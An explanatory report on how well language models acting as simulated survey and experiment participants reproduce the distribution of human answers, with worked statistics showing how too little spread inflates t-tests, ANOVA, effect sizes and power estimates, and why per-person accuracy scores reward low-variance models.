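# Distributional alignment when language models simulate participants in social-science experiments

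## Simulated participants, experiments and three ways to match human answers

Experiments in psychology, political science and economics depend on volunteers who read something and answer questions about it, and recruiting enough of them is slow and expensive. Since about 2022, researchers have tried asking large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the same questions. The researchers describe a person to the model, show it what a participant would see, and ask for that person's answer. A model prompted this way is called a simulated participant.

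Distributional alignment is how closely the answers of many simulated participants, as a group, resemble those of real people. It covers whether the averages match, whether opinions vary as much, and whether the same answers are common or rare. A simulation can match the group's answers well and still be wrong about nearly everyone in the sample. It can also come fairly close to each person's answer while leaving out most of the disagreement between people.

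The idea goes back to two papers. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, gave GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, thousands of short first-person backstories based on real respondents to American political surveys, and called the simulated respondents "silicon samples". Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, simulated four classic experiments, including Stanley Milgram's test of whether people will give a stranger electric shocks when told to. The simulations reproduced three of the classic findings. The fourth experiment relies on many people guessing a quantity, mostly wrongly. The newer models did not reproduce these errors, and most of their simulated participants gave the exact melting point of aluminium.

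Interest has grown a good deal since then. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) lists the attractions of simulated participants: their answers are cheap and nearly instant, they can complete longer questionnaires because a model does not get tired, and they give access to groups that are hard to survey, such as elites and small minorities.

### An experiment with two conditions

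Suppose a researcher wants to know whether gloomy economic news makes people worry. Half of the participants read a headline about how few young Americans have any savings, and the other half read no headline. Everyone then rates their worry about the US economy from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very). This example is adapted from Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*. Each version of what participants see is called a condition, and the question whose answers the researcher compares is called the outcome.

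Researchers randomly assign participants to read the headline or not. With enough participants, the two groups will be alike on average in age, politics, temperament and all other traits, including unmeasured ones. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the headline is the likely reason.

In a hypothetical experiment with five people per condition, those who read no headline answer 2, 2, 4, 6 and 6, so their mean is 4. The standard deviation, which this report calls the spread, describes how far answers typically lie from the mean. Here the distances from the mean are 2, 2, 0, 2 and 2, and their squares add up to 16. Dividing 16 by one less than the number of people gives 4, and the square root of 4 gives a spread of 2 points. The headline readers answer 3, 3, 5, 7 and 7, so their mean is 5 and their spread is again 2. The treatment effect is the difference between the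 two means, here 1 point on the scale.

Real experiments are much larger. Kolluri and colleagues collected 210 of them, and the average study had about 1,900 participants. Hullman and colleagues write the hypothesis behind such a study as

E[Y | S = s₁] > E[Y | S = s₂]

where Y is a person's answer, s₁ and s₂ are the two texts, and E stands for the average over the whole population. No individual appears in this formula. Each participant here saw only one condition, so nobody can know how worried a headline reader would have been without the headline. (Some experiments show every participant several conditions, which gets round this in part.)

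### How a language model produces an answer

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). In an example from Argyle and colleagues, a model might give "home" a high probability and "bananas" a low one after "Can you come", and changing "come" to "eat" reverses this. To write a longer text, the software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

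Researchers simulate a participant by choosing the text that comes before the model's answer. Kolluri and colleagues tell the model that it is a survey respondent and then give it a persona, a description of the person. One persona is a 29-year-old woman with some college education who has never married, lives in a household of six and is somewhat liberal. The prompt then gives the text for the experimental condition and the question, and instructs the model to return only a number. Researchers repeat this for every participant in the real study, changing the persona each time. Some personas are much more detailed, and Hullman and colleagues use the term "digital twin" for a simulation built from one person's earlier survey answers or interview transcripts.

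A researcher can collect one drawn answer per persona, as one would from a person. Where the possible answers form a short fixed list, Aher and colleagues instead read the probabilities directly. If s is the prompt and c₁ to cₖ are the permitted answers, the probability of answer i is

pᵢ = p(cᵢ | s) / Z, with Z = p(c₁ | s) + … + p(cₖ | s)

Z is the share of the model's probability that falls on permitted answers. Aher and colleagues reworded their prompts until Z was close to 1 before looking at the experiment's results, so that they could not choose a wording because it produced the finding they hoped for.

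Temperature is a setting that changes how adventurous the draw is. Inside the model each candidate token has a score, and the software divides all scores by the temperature T before turning them into probabilities:

pᵢ ∝ exp(scoreᵢ / T)

At temperature T = 1, the model samples each token according to its own probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the most likely token, and near zero the model gives the same answer every time. Higher temperatures make the probabilities more even. Adjusting temperature works poorly for reproducing human disagreement because of how developers train the models.

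Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a large amount of text. They then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly, which produces the instruction-tuned model that chatbot users interact with. This further training tends to concentrate probability on one answer. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compares base and tuned versions of the same models when asked to pick a number. In one pair, asked for a number from 1 to 30, the base model's most likely answer was 17, with a probability of 0.178, while the tuned version gave 15 a probability of 0.993.

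Survey questions show a similar pattern. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave GPT-4o, an instruction-tuned model from 2024, 100 combinations of persona and question, 50 times each at temperature 1. In 57% of the combinations, all 50 answers were the same. In separate tests, they asked the model to follow a stated distribution, such as producing one option 70% of the time and another 30%. On some of these tasks, the gap between the top two scores exceeded 14, which means odds of more than a million to one. Restoring a 70/30 split from there would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2. Some later models have a lower limit. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum titled *GPT-5 models*, a user reproduces an error message according to which the model accepts only the default value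 of 1.

If a model always gives the same answer for the same persona, all the spread among simulated participants has to come from differences between personas, even though real people with identical profiles often disagree. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) shows how much the persona can matter, using recent models whose weights anyone can download, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.8. Without a persona, simulated answers to a five-point questionnaire left two of the five options unused on every question, whatever the temperature. Adding a persona based on one other questionnaire restored most of the range.

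*SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of simulated human behaviour, found that base models come closer to the distribution of human answers on questions that divide people, while instruction-tuned models do better where most people agree. Base models are also harder to obtain, since the leading companies mostly sell the tuned versions.

### Item means, distributions and individual answers

What should it mean for simulated answers to match human ones? Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, start by splitting every human answer into two parts. One is the item mean, the average human answer to that question. The other is the person's deviation from it:

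answer of person p to item i = mean of item i + deviation of person p on item i

In an experiment, the same question has a separate mean under each condition. Ahn and colleagues derive three increasingly demanding levels of match from this split. The five people who read no headline, here named Anna, Ben, Carla, David and Eva, can illustrate all three. Their answers were 2, 2, 4, 6 and 6.

Matching item means requires only that the average simulated answer equal the average human answer. A model that answers 4 for all five people meets this requirement. If it also answers 5 for every headline reader, it gets the treatment effect exactly right, even though its answers don't vary within either group.

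To match the distribution of human answers, simulated answers must vary around their mean as much as human answers do, and in the same shape. Shape needs a separate check because the mean and spread can both be close to the human values while the pattern of answers is wrong. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, had three recent models predict how 340 respondents to a large American survey had answered a question on whether vaccines are safe. Gemini 3 Flash's average answer was off by only 0.05 on a five-point scale, and the variance of its answers (the square of the standard deviation) was 91% of the human figure. But 63% of its answers fell into a single category, and it predicted the neutral option for 1% of respondents, when 26% had chosen it.

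Matching individual answers also requires each person's simulated deviation to equal their actual deviation, so Anna must get 2 and Eva must get 6.

Ahn and colleagues separate this last requirement from the others with a thought experiment that shuffles a perfect set of predictions for one question among the people. Anna and Ben now get 6, David and Eva get 2, and Carla keeps her 4. The mean is still 4, the spread is still 2, and a chart of the answers looks the same, but four of the five predictions are wrong by 4 points. So no check on the mean or the distribution can show that a simulation captures anything about particular people.

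Ahn and colleagues also ran the shuffle on real data. They took predictions that GPT-4.1 had made for 1,728 participants from detailed personas and, 10,000 times, reassigned each participant's predictions to someone else in the same study. They measured the squared correlation between simulated and human deviations, which they call de-meaned R². It was 4.44% with the correct pairing and never exceeded 0.036% under reassignment. The personas therefore carried some information about individuals, though not much.

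Perfect individual answers would guarantee a perfect distribution, but a modest improvement in individual answers does not guarantee a better distribution. When Huang and Lee rewrote their prompts in the style of a formal survey record, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed better with individual respondents about their confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety, but its overall distribution of answers moved further from the human one. The three levels also leave out how answers combine across questions. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, point out that every question can match separately while the combinations of answers match no real respondent.

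### What researchers have checked

Most researchers who use simulated answers have checked only means or similar group-level figures against human answers. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that apply the method and sorted them by the most demanding check in each. In 35 papers, the researchers compared only item means or other group-level figures. In 11 they compared distributions, and in 6 they compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions.

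The 52 papers all favour the method; Ahn and colleagues put 16 critical papers in a separate group and did not grade them. Under their strict rules, a histogram alone does not count as a check on the distribution, which is partly why the founding paper by Argyle and colleagues is among the 35. The paper by Aher and colleagues is among the 11 because it reports how widely the guesses varied. The 11 papers checked the distribution, but the models' answers did not always match the human ones. In the study by Aher and colleagues, the middle half of the guesses from several models did not vary at all, while the middle half of human guesses spanned hundreds of units. Another of the 11 papers found that the spread within groups was 44.8% smaller for GPT-4 than for the original human participants.

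*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a separate review of 21 prominent simulation papers, offers some support for the same conclusion. Many of the papers simulated groups of interacting agents. Fourteen compared their results with human data. All 14 checked the mean, 9 also checked the variance, and most of those 9 found less variation in the simulations than among people.

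### The claim about experiments

Kolluri and colleagues argue that experimenters should care more about distributional alignment than about individual accuracy, which is how close each simulated answer comes, on average, to the answer of the person being simulated. They measure alignment by the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn the simulated distribution into the human one, and compute it separately for each outcome under each condition.

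The main reason Kolluri and colleagues give is that researchers run experiments to compare answers across conditions, and the usual methods for this (t-tests, ANOVA and regressions) all depend on how answers are distributed under each condition. They add that no improvement in the model can raise individual accuracy beyond a certain limit. A persona made of age, sex, income and party fits thousands of real people, who would not all give the same answer, so no single prediction can be right for all of them.

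This argument is strongest for a plain comparison of two groups, where it makes no difference who gave which answer. Shuffling answers among the participants within one condition leaves the means, the spreads and the treatment effect unchanged. But if the researcher also asks whether the headline worried Republicans more than Democrats, the same shuffle ruins the analysis, because the answers are no longer matched to the right party. The main score that Kolluri and colleagues use would not change after this shuffle, because it pools everyone in a condition.

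## What t-tests, ANOVA and regressions need from the answers

In an appendix, Kolluri and colleagues narrow their claim about the usual methods, noting that a t-test comparing two groups relies only on each group's mean and standard deviation. The formulas for the t-test, ANOVA and regression show where the spread of answers enters each analysis and how much a simulation with too little spread will change the result.

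One example works for t-tests, ANOVA and regressions. In a larger version of the headline experiment, 100 people read no headline and rate their worry about the economy at 4.0 on average. Another 100 read the headline and average 4.3, so the treatment effect is 0.3 points. The spread is 1.5 points in both groups.

### Cohen's d and the t-test

Whether 0.3 points is a lot depends on how much people differ anyway. Cohen's d therefore expresses the treatment effect in units of the spread:

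d = (M₂ − M₁) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the two means, and s is the pooled spread, which is the square root of the average of the two groups' variances, weighted by each group's number of people minus one. Both groups here have a spread of 1.5, so s is 1.5 and d is 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, although Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, warns that these labels are arbitrary.

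The t-test compares the same difference with the amount by which two group means would differ through the luck of who ended up in which group:

t = (M₂ − M₁) / (s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups. The denominator is the standard error of the difference, which in the example is 1.5 × √(1/100 + 1/100) = 0.212, so t is 0.3 / 0.212 = 1.41. If the headline had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least this wide, in either direction, in about 16% of such experiments (p ≈ 0.16). Most researchers want p below 0.05 before they call a result statistically significant, so they would treat this one as inconclusive.

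### ANOVA

Analysis of variance, or ANOVA, handles any number of conditions. Its test statistic F divides the variation between the condition means by the variation among people within the same condition:

F = [Σ nⱼ(Mⱼ − M)² / (g − 1)] / [Σ (nⱼ − 1)sⱼ² / (N − g)]

Here g is the number of conditions, N is the total number of people, M is the mean of everyone's answers, and nⱼ, Mⱼ and sⱼ are the number of people, mean and standard deviation in condition j. In the example, the overall mean is 4.15 and each group's mean lies 0.15 away from it. The numerator is therefore (100 × 0.15² + 100 × 0.15²) / 1 = 4.5. The denominator is the variance within the groups, 1.5² = 2.25. F is 4.5 / 2.25 = 2.0, which equals t², as it always does with two conditions.

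Researchers usually report F together with η² (eta squared), the share of the total variation in the answers that is associated with the condition. The squared distances of the answers from the overall mean add up to 450, and the difference between the conditions accounts for 4.5 of that, so η² is 1%.

### Regression

A regression writes each answer as a starting level, plus an effect if the person saw the headline, plus whatever is left over:

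answer = a + b × T + residual

T is 1 for headline readers and 0 for everyone else. The coefficient b is then the treatment effect, 0.3. Its standard error is

SE(b) = s_res / √Σ(Tᵢ − T̄)²

where s_res is the spread of the residuals and T̄ is the average of T. With half of the 200 people in each condition the sum is 200 × 0.25 = 50, and the standard error is 1.5 / √50 = 0.212, the same as in the t-test. R², the share of variation that the regression explains, equals one minus the squared residuals over the total squared variation. It comes to 1%, the same as η².

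A regression can also include other things known about the participants, such as age or party. These explain part of the variation that would otherwise be in the residuals, so s_res and the standard error of b both fall. This matters a good deal for simulated participants because of how personas work.

### The same means with half the spread

A model could simulate the experiment and get both means exactly right, but give answers with a spread of 0.75 when people's answers have a spread of 1.5.

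| | Human answers | Simulated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Means | 4.0 and 4.3 | 4.0 and 4.3 |
| Spread | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Treatment effect | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.12 to 0.72 | 0.09 to 0.51 |
| Cohen's d | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| t | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| p | about 0.16 | about 0.005 |
| F | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| R² and η² | about 1% | about 4% |
| People needed per condition | about 392 | about 98 |

An inconclusive experiment has become a clearly significant one, although the simulation is right about the average person in both groups.

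The general rule follows from putting k × s in place of s in each formula, where k is the spread ratio, the simulated spread divided by the human one. If the means and the number of people stay the same, and k is the same in every condition, then

simulated d = d / k, simulated t = t / k, simulated F = F / k²

When R² is small, it grows by a factor of roughly 1/k², where k is the simulated spread as a fraction of the human spread. The exact value is R² / (R² + k²(1 − R²)). Spread also affects d and η², which *Generalized Cohen's d for Multiple Means and Polytomous Settings* lists with R² as the effect sizes researchers report most often. On World Values Survey questions, *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found that simulated samples kept about 24% of the human spread, which in an experiment would multiply t by about 4 and F by about 17.

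Models also get the treatment effect itself wrong. If a simulation multiplies the effect by m and the spread by k, it multiplies d by m / k. A model that halves both will reproduce the human d exactly, so agreement on d does not show that either is right. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) puts different experiments on one scale by converting published t, F and correlation statistics into d, using for example d = t × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). On that scale, a simulation with perfect means and half the spread looks the same as one with the right spread that doubles every effect, so disagreement on d does not show which part is wrong.

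*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) reports a case of this with real data. In the study, 522 participants rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10, and some also saw an AI-generated label of each headline's accuracy. Three models answered as the same participants, and the researchers ran the same ANOVA on each set of answers. They reported partial η², which excludes variation due to the other factors in the ANOVA from the total. The label's partial η² was about 0.003 for people, 0.002 for GPT-5.2, 0.001 for Google's Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) and 0.168 for Meta's Llama 3.2 (3 billion).

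Llama's partial η² of 0.168 could mean that its ratings moved by as many points as people's with about one-eighth of the residual spread, or that they moved much further. Partial η² alone cannot distinguish these explanations or confirm that GPT-5.2 matched people. The evidence for GPT-5.2 is stronger because Hoq and Weninger also compared the raw rating changes for each headline, and the model's were close to the human ones.

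### Planning a real study from simulated answers

The last row of the table matters to anyone who uses a simulation to decide how many people to recruit. Power is the probability that a study will detect an effect that really exists, and 80% is the usual minimum. For two equal groups and the 0.05 threshold, the number of people needed in each is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where 1.96 comes from the threshold and 0.84 from the 80%. With d = 0.2 this gives 392, and with d = 0.4 it gives 98. The required number shrinks by k², so half the spread means a quarter of the people. A researcher who trusted the simulation and recruited 98 people per group would have about a 29% chance of detecting the effect.

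Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, did this power calculation with answers from ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model that played respondents to the American National Election Study. They looked at whether partisans' preference for their own party over the other, on a 0-to-100 warmth scale, had grown since 2012. It had grown by 7.8 points in the human data, with a standard deviation of 31.4, and by 12.5 points in the simulated data, with a standard deviation of 16.1. Detecting the growth with 80% power would take 129 respondents according to the human data and 16 according to the simulated data.

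The low spread accounts for most of that gap. With the human effect of 7.8 and the simulated spread of 16.1, the calculation would have given about 35 respondents, and the exaggerated effect accounts for the rest of the reduction. A study of 16 real people would have had about a 15% chance of detecting the increase. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, cites the case as a general warning about sample-size planning. Lin adds that many answers from one model are not independent observations, which is another reason ordinary formulas overstate the certainty of simulated results.

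### Variation between personas and within one persona

A model can lose half the spread without being wrong about the average answer of any persona. The people who fit one persona do not all give the same answer, so the variance of human answers under a condition has two parts:

variance of all answers = variance between persona averages + average variance within a persona

Suppose that personas account for a quarter of the variance in the headline experiment. The total variance is 1.5² = 2.25, of which about 0.56 lies between personas and 1.69 within them. Now suppose a model always answers with the true average level of worry among people who fit the persona. Its means are right under both conditions, and so is its treatment effect. But its answers vary only between personas, so their variance is 0.56 and their standard deviation is 0.75, as shown in the simulated column of the table.

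This model leaves out the disagreement among people who share a description, which makes up three quarters of the human variance in the denominator of the t-test. That disagreement includes noise as well as lasting differences, since the same person might answer 4 today and 5 next week. A simulation has to reproduce both for its t-statistic to match. If a model gives every persona its exact average answer, the spread ratio equals the square root of the share of human variance that lies between personas.

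That share depends heavily on the question. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) studied ten datasets of human ratings of texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness and irony. What was known about the raters explained at most 10.6% of the variance in any dataset. Some of the remaining variance came from differences between the texts. Excluding that part, Hu and Collier's figures put the highest share at about 15%, which would mean a spread ratio below 0.4. For votes in the 2012 US presidential election, where the description of each voter included political attitudes, the share was about 72%, so fixed answers would lose much less of the spread.

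Real models depart from this ideal in a way that partly hides the loss. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, gave two models from 2025 the profiles of 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey and compared the models' answers to 15 attitude questions with the respondents' own. Profiles accounted for 19% of the variance in people's answers. Differences between profiles produced variance equal to 62% of the human total in Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers and 47% in GPT-5-mini's, so both models exaggerated how much a profile matters. Asking again with the same profile restored little of the remaining variance, because repeated answers varied only 12% as much as the answers of people whose profiles predicted the same answer.

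Suchecki and Florès also report how much of each model's own variance the profile explains (70% and 73%). The two sets of figures imply overall spread ratios of roughly 0.94 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.80 for GPT-5-mini. A check on the overall spread would therefore show almost nothing wrong with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a plain t-test on its answers would have about the right denominator.

With simulated answers, a regression that controls for the profile would understate the standard error, because s_res contains only the spread that the profile leaves unexplained. As a fraction of the overall human spread, that unexplained spread is about 0.90 for people, 0.52 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.41 for GPT-5-mini. The survey contained no experiment, but if a treatment shifted all three sets of answers equally, its t in such a regression would be about 1.7 times too large for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.2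 times too large for GPT-5-mini. Experimenters often add such controls to make their estimates more precise. On these figures, the controls would cut the standard error by about 10% for people and 45% for Gemini.

### What each analysis needs

How much of the human distribution a simulation must reproduce depends on the planned analysis.

| Planned analysis | What simulated answers must match |
|---|---|
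| Treatment effect in scale points | The difference between the condition means |
| Cohen's d, t-test, ANOVA, regression on condition alone | The difference between the means, and the spread within each condition |
| Any of these with a yes/no outcome | The share of "yes" under each condition |
| Regression with persona variables, or effects by subgroup | Also how answers relate to those variables, and the spread they leave unexplained |
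| Comparison of the same people under two conditions | Also the correlation between each person's two answers |
| Analyses of scales made of several questions | Also the correlations between the questions |
| Ordered regression, quantile regression | The share of people giving each answer |
| Tests for polarisation | The spread and shape under each condition |

The treatment effect in scale points depends only on the two group means, and it can be right even when both means are quite far off. If the human means are 4.0 for the control group and 4.3 for the headline readers, a model that gives 5.0 and 5.3 is a full point too high for both groups but still finds the 0.3 difference. Small errors in opposite directions do more harm. If the model's mean is 0.15 too high for the control group and 0.15 too low for the headline readers, both means are 4.15 and the effect disappears, though each distribution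 is very nearly in the right place.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, compared three small language models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) with ordinary regression models, using an experiment on climate messages with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. The language models' errors on individual answers were 1.07 times as large as the regressions' errors, but their errors on treatment effects were 2.10 times as large, at around 9 points on a 100-point scale.

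With a hundred or so people in each condition, the t-test, ANOVA and ordinary regression depend mainly on the mean and spread of the answers. The shape of the distribution matters little, because averages of that many answers on a short scale are nearly normally distributed whatever shape the answers have. Gemini 3 Flash's answers about vaccine safety had the wrong shape, but nearly the right mean and 91% of the human variance. If both conditions of an experiment came out like that, t would be about 5% too large. On this point, the appendix of Kolluri and colleagues is more accurate than their main text. Their Wasserstein score also penalises errors of shape that would not change a t-test.

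**Yes/no outcomes.** When people can only answer yes or no, the share p who say yes determines the standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.49 at 40%. Matching the mean therefore matches the whole distribution, so a simulation that gets the share right in both groups also gets the t-test right, given the same group sizes. If the model pushes the share towards 0% or 100%, the standard deviation falls too, to 0.22 at 5%.

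**The same people twice.** Some experiments measure each person under both conditions, for example before and after reading the headline. The test then works on each person's change, and the spread of the changes is

s_diff = √(s₁² + s₂² − 2 r s₁ s₂)

where r is the correlation between a person's two answers. With a spread of 1.5 each time, an effect of 0.3 and 100 people, t is 1.41 if r is 0, 2.0 if r is 0.5 and 4.5 if r is 0.9. Lakens shows the same thing with ten pairs of film ratings. Treated as the ratings of twenty different people they give t = 2.52, and as those of ten people who each saw both films they give t = 4.74.

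The means and spreads under each condition are identical in all these cases, so comparing one condition at a time cannot detect a wrong r. The 210 studies that Kolluri and colleagues collected include designs of this kind. If a model moved every persona up by exactly the same amount, the changes would have no spread, and the formula for t would divide by zero.

Regressions on persona variables give wrong coefficients when the model assigns answers to the wrong kinds of people. When Bisbee and colleagues regressed warmth towards various social groups on respondents' characteristics, 48% of the coefficients from ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo's answers differed significantly from the human ones, and about a third of those had the opposite sign.

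### A treatment that moves people apart

Studying polarisation requires the most from a simulation. Suppose a divisive politician's speech on the economy reassures supporters and alarms opponents. Out of 100 people who read nothing, 20 answer 3, 60 answer 4 and 20 answer 5. Out of 100 who read the speech, 40 answer 2, 20 answer 4 and 40 answer 6. Both means are 4, so the treatment effect, d, t, F and R² are all zero. A model that gave both groups the answers of the people who read nothing would reproduce all of these statistics but miss the polarisation.

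The standard deviations are 0.64 and 1.80, so the variance is about eight times as large among those who read the speech. With groups of this size and roughly bell-shaped answers, chance seldom produces a ratio above 1.5. Quantile regression, which estimates how a treatment moves a chosen percentile instead of the mean, would also find the effect. The 10th percentile falls from 3 to 2, the 90th rises from 5 to 6, and the median stays at 4.

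Ordered regression models the share of people at or below each answer. Here the share at or below 3 rises from 20% to 40%, while the share at or below 4 falls from 80% to 60%. The standard version allows only one shift for the whole scale, so the two movements cancel out and it finds no difference. A version with a separate shift at each point on the scale would detect both.

An experimenter who sees unequal variances can conclude that the treatment affected some people differently from others. *Randomization Inference for Treatment Effect Variation* (2014) explains that if a treatment added the same amount to everyone's answer, the variance could not change. *Optimal Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) notes that a change in variance may be easier to detect than separate effects in several subgroups, since each subgroup has fewer people. A simulation that shrinks the spread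 by the same factor k under both conditions preserves the ratio of variances, because k² cancels out. The ratio is distorted when the model compresses the divided group more than the undivided one. Cohen's d also becomes ambiguous when a treatment changes the spread, so Lakens recommends Glass's Δ in that case, which divides the difference in means by the control group's standard deviation.

Equal variances do not show that a treatment affected everyone alike. Volkmann (2020), in *On the Relationship between Treatment Effect Heterogeneity and the Variability Ratio*, constructs a case in which the treated and untreated groups have the same spread but the effects differ from person to person. In the simplest example, a speech moves half of the participants from 3 to 5 and the other half from 5 to 3. Every answer changes by two points, but the whole distribution is the same with the speech as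 without it. A model that ignored the speech completely could therefore match the human distribution perfectly under both conditions.

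## Scoring simulated answers one person at a time

The t-test, ANOVA and regression compare groups of answers. Individual accuracy instead compares each simulated answer with the real participant's own. Kolluri and colleagues calculate it as

accuracy = 1 − (1/N) × Σ |simulated answer − human answer| / (r_max − r_min)

N is the number of answers, and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest answers that people gave to the question under that condition. Dividing by the range makes questions with different scales comparable. If people used the full 1-to-7 scale, a simulated answer of 4 for someone who answered 6 is off by two points out of a possible six, so its accuracy is 67%. The published figures are averaged within each study, then across studies.

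The score is easy to interpret, but it favours models whose answers vary too little. A model that reproduced the human distribution perfectly would score no better than one that gave the same well-chosen answer for everybody, and would usually score worse.

### Why a constant answer beats a perfect simulation

Let r be the answer of a randomly chosen person who fits a given persona. A perfect simulation given only the persona draws its answer X from the distribution of answers among all people who fit it. A much cruder model always answers m, the median of that distribution.

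The median has the smallest average distance from the answers. A prediction below the median gets closer to at least half of the people when it moves up, so its average error cannot rise until it passes the median, and the same holds from above. For every fixed answer x, therefore,

E|m − r| ≤ E|x − r|

and averaging over all the answers x that the perfect simulation might draw gives

E|m − r| ≤ E|X − r|

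The left side is the constant's expected error, and the right side is the perfect simulation's. The perfect simulation's error is at most twice the constant's, because |X − r| can't exceed |X − m| + |r − m|, and the average of each of those two distances is the constant's error. For bell-shaped answers, the perfect simulation's error is 1.41 times as large.

Squared error gives a cleaner result. The best constant is then the mean, and its expected squared error is the variance of the answers, σ². X and r are independent and have the same mean and variance, so the perfect simulation's expected error is

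E(X − r)² = Var(X) + Var(r) = 2σ²

which is exactly twice as much, whatever the shape of the distribution.

Kolluri and colleagues illustrate the problem with ten men, all aged 42, who answer the same question. Five answer 0, two answer 1 and three answer 2. A perfect simulation would answer 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities of 50%, 20% and 30%. Its average error is 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.8 for a man who answered 0, also 0.8 for a man who answered 1, and 1.2 for a man who answered 2. The average over all ten men is 0.92, and dividing by the range of 2 gives 0.46.

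| Simulation | Average error | Accuracy | Spread of its answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws from the true distribution | 0.92 | 54% | 0.87 |
| Always answers 1 | 0.80 | 60% | 0 |
| Always answers 0 | 0.80 | 60% | 0 |

The two constants tie because, when the men are sorted by answer, the fifth answers 0 and the sixth answers 1, so both values are medians. Counting exact matches instead of distances doesn't help, because the perfect simulation would match a man's answer 38% of the time, while a model that always gave the most common answer, 0, would match it 50% of the time.

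### How much this matters in real experiments

Predicting the same answer for everyone scores better than drawing at random from human answers only if that answer is well chosen. Kolluri and colleagues compared two predictors on 40 studies. One always gave the midpoint of the scale, and the other drew at random from people's answers under the same condition. The midpoint scored higher in only 30% of cases. If most people answer 6 or 7 out of 7, always answering 4 is a poor guess. The median human answer would have scored at least as well as the random draws in every case, apart from chance variation in the draws, but a researcher with no human data does not know the median.

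A language model can often predict the typical answer fairly well, which gives it an advantage over the midpoint rule. Kolluri and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o is highly accurate partly because its answers cluster in the middle of the scale, though they did not test this. With every scale converted to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation was 0.154 for GPT-4o, 0.192 for people and 0.195 for a version of Meta's Llama 3 that the researchers had trained further on the results of other experiments. The spread ratios are therefore 0.80 for GPT-4o and 1.02 for the retrained Llama. GPT-4o may also be more accurate because it has learned more about people than the much smaller Llama.

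Either way, the choice of score decides which model looks best. Their results on the 40 studies, none of which the retrained models had seen, include these:

| Model | Accuracy (higher is better) | Wasserstein distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 0.174 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 72.9% | 0.205 |
| The same Qwen, retrained on experiments | 69.5% | 0.151 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 70.3% | 0.219 |
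| The same Llama, retrained on experiments | 69.1% | 0.153 |
| Answers spread evenly over the scale | 61.2% | 0.203 |

The original Qwen ties with GPT-4o on accuracy and beats evenly spread answers by almost 12 points, but its answer distribution is slightly farther from the human one than evenly spread answers, which contain no information about people. A researcher choosing a model by accuracy would have rejected both retrained models, although their answers were the closest to the human distributions that a t-test would use.

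### A baseline that ignores the person

Ahn and colleagues asked how much of language models' reported accuracy comes from using information about individual people. They compared the models with an item-mean baseline, which predicts that each participant will give the average of other participants' answers to the same question, without using age, politics or anything else in the persona.

The comparison used four public datasets. In Twin-2K-500, 2,058 people answered more than 500 questions over four rounds. The Megastudy covers 18 further studies, with participants recruited from the same pool. SocSci210 is Kolluri and colleagues' collection of 210 experiments, and ANES contains Argyle and colleagues' GPT-3 predictions for the 2016 American election survey. The simulated answers for SocSci210 come from a version of Qwen retrained to predict individual answers, and those for the other datasets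 come from models that the original researchers ran.

| Dataset | Model | Model's accuracy | Item-mean baseline | De-meaned R² | Median spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy | GPT-4.1 | 75.80 | 76.91 | 4.44% | 0.63 |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.65 | 75.56 | 5.28% | 0.58 |
| SocSci210 | Retrained Qwen2.5 | 71.36 | 73.30 | 1.83% | 0.49 |
| ANES | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.77% | 0.99 |

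The baseline scored higher in all four, by 1.1 to 2.9 points. It did so using the mean as its constant prediction, even though the median would do at least as well on absolute error. The accuracy formula differs somewhat between datasets, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

In SocSci210, the researchers computed the baseline's averages separately for each condition. Its predictions therefore estimate every treatment effect almost perfectly but barely vary within a condition, so a t-test on them would produce an enormous t even for the smallest effect.

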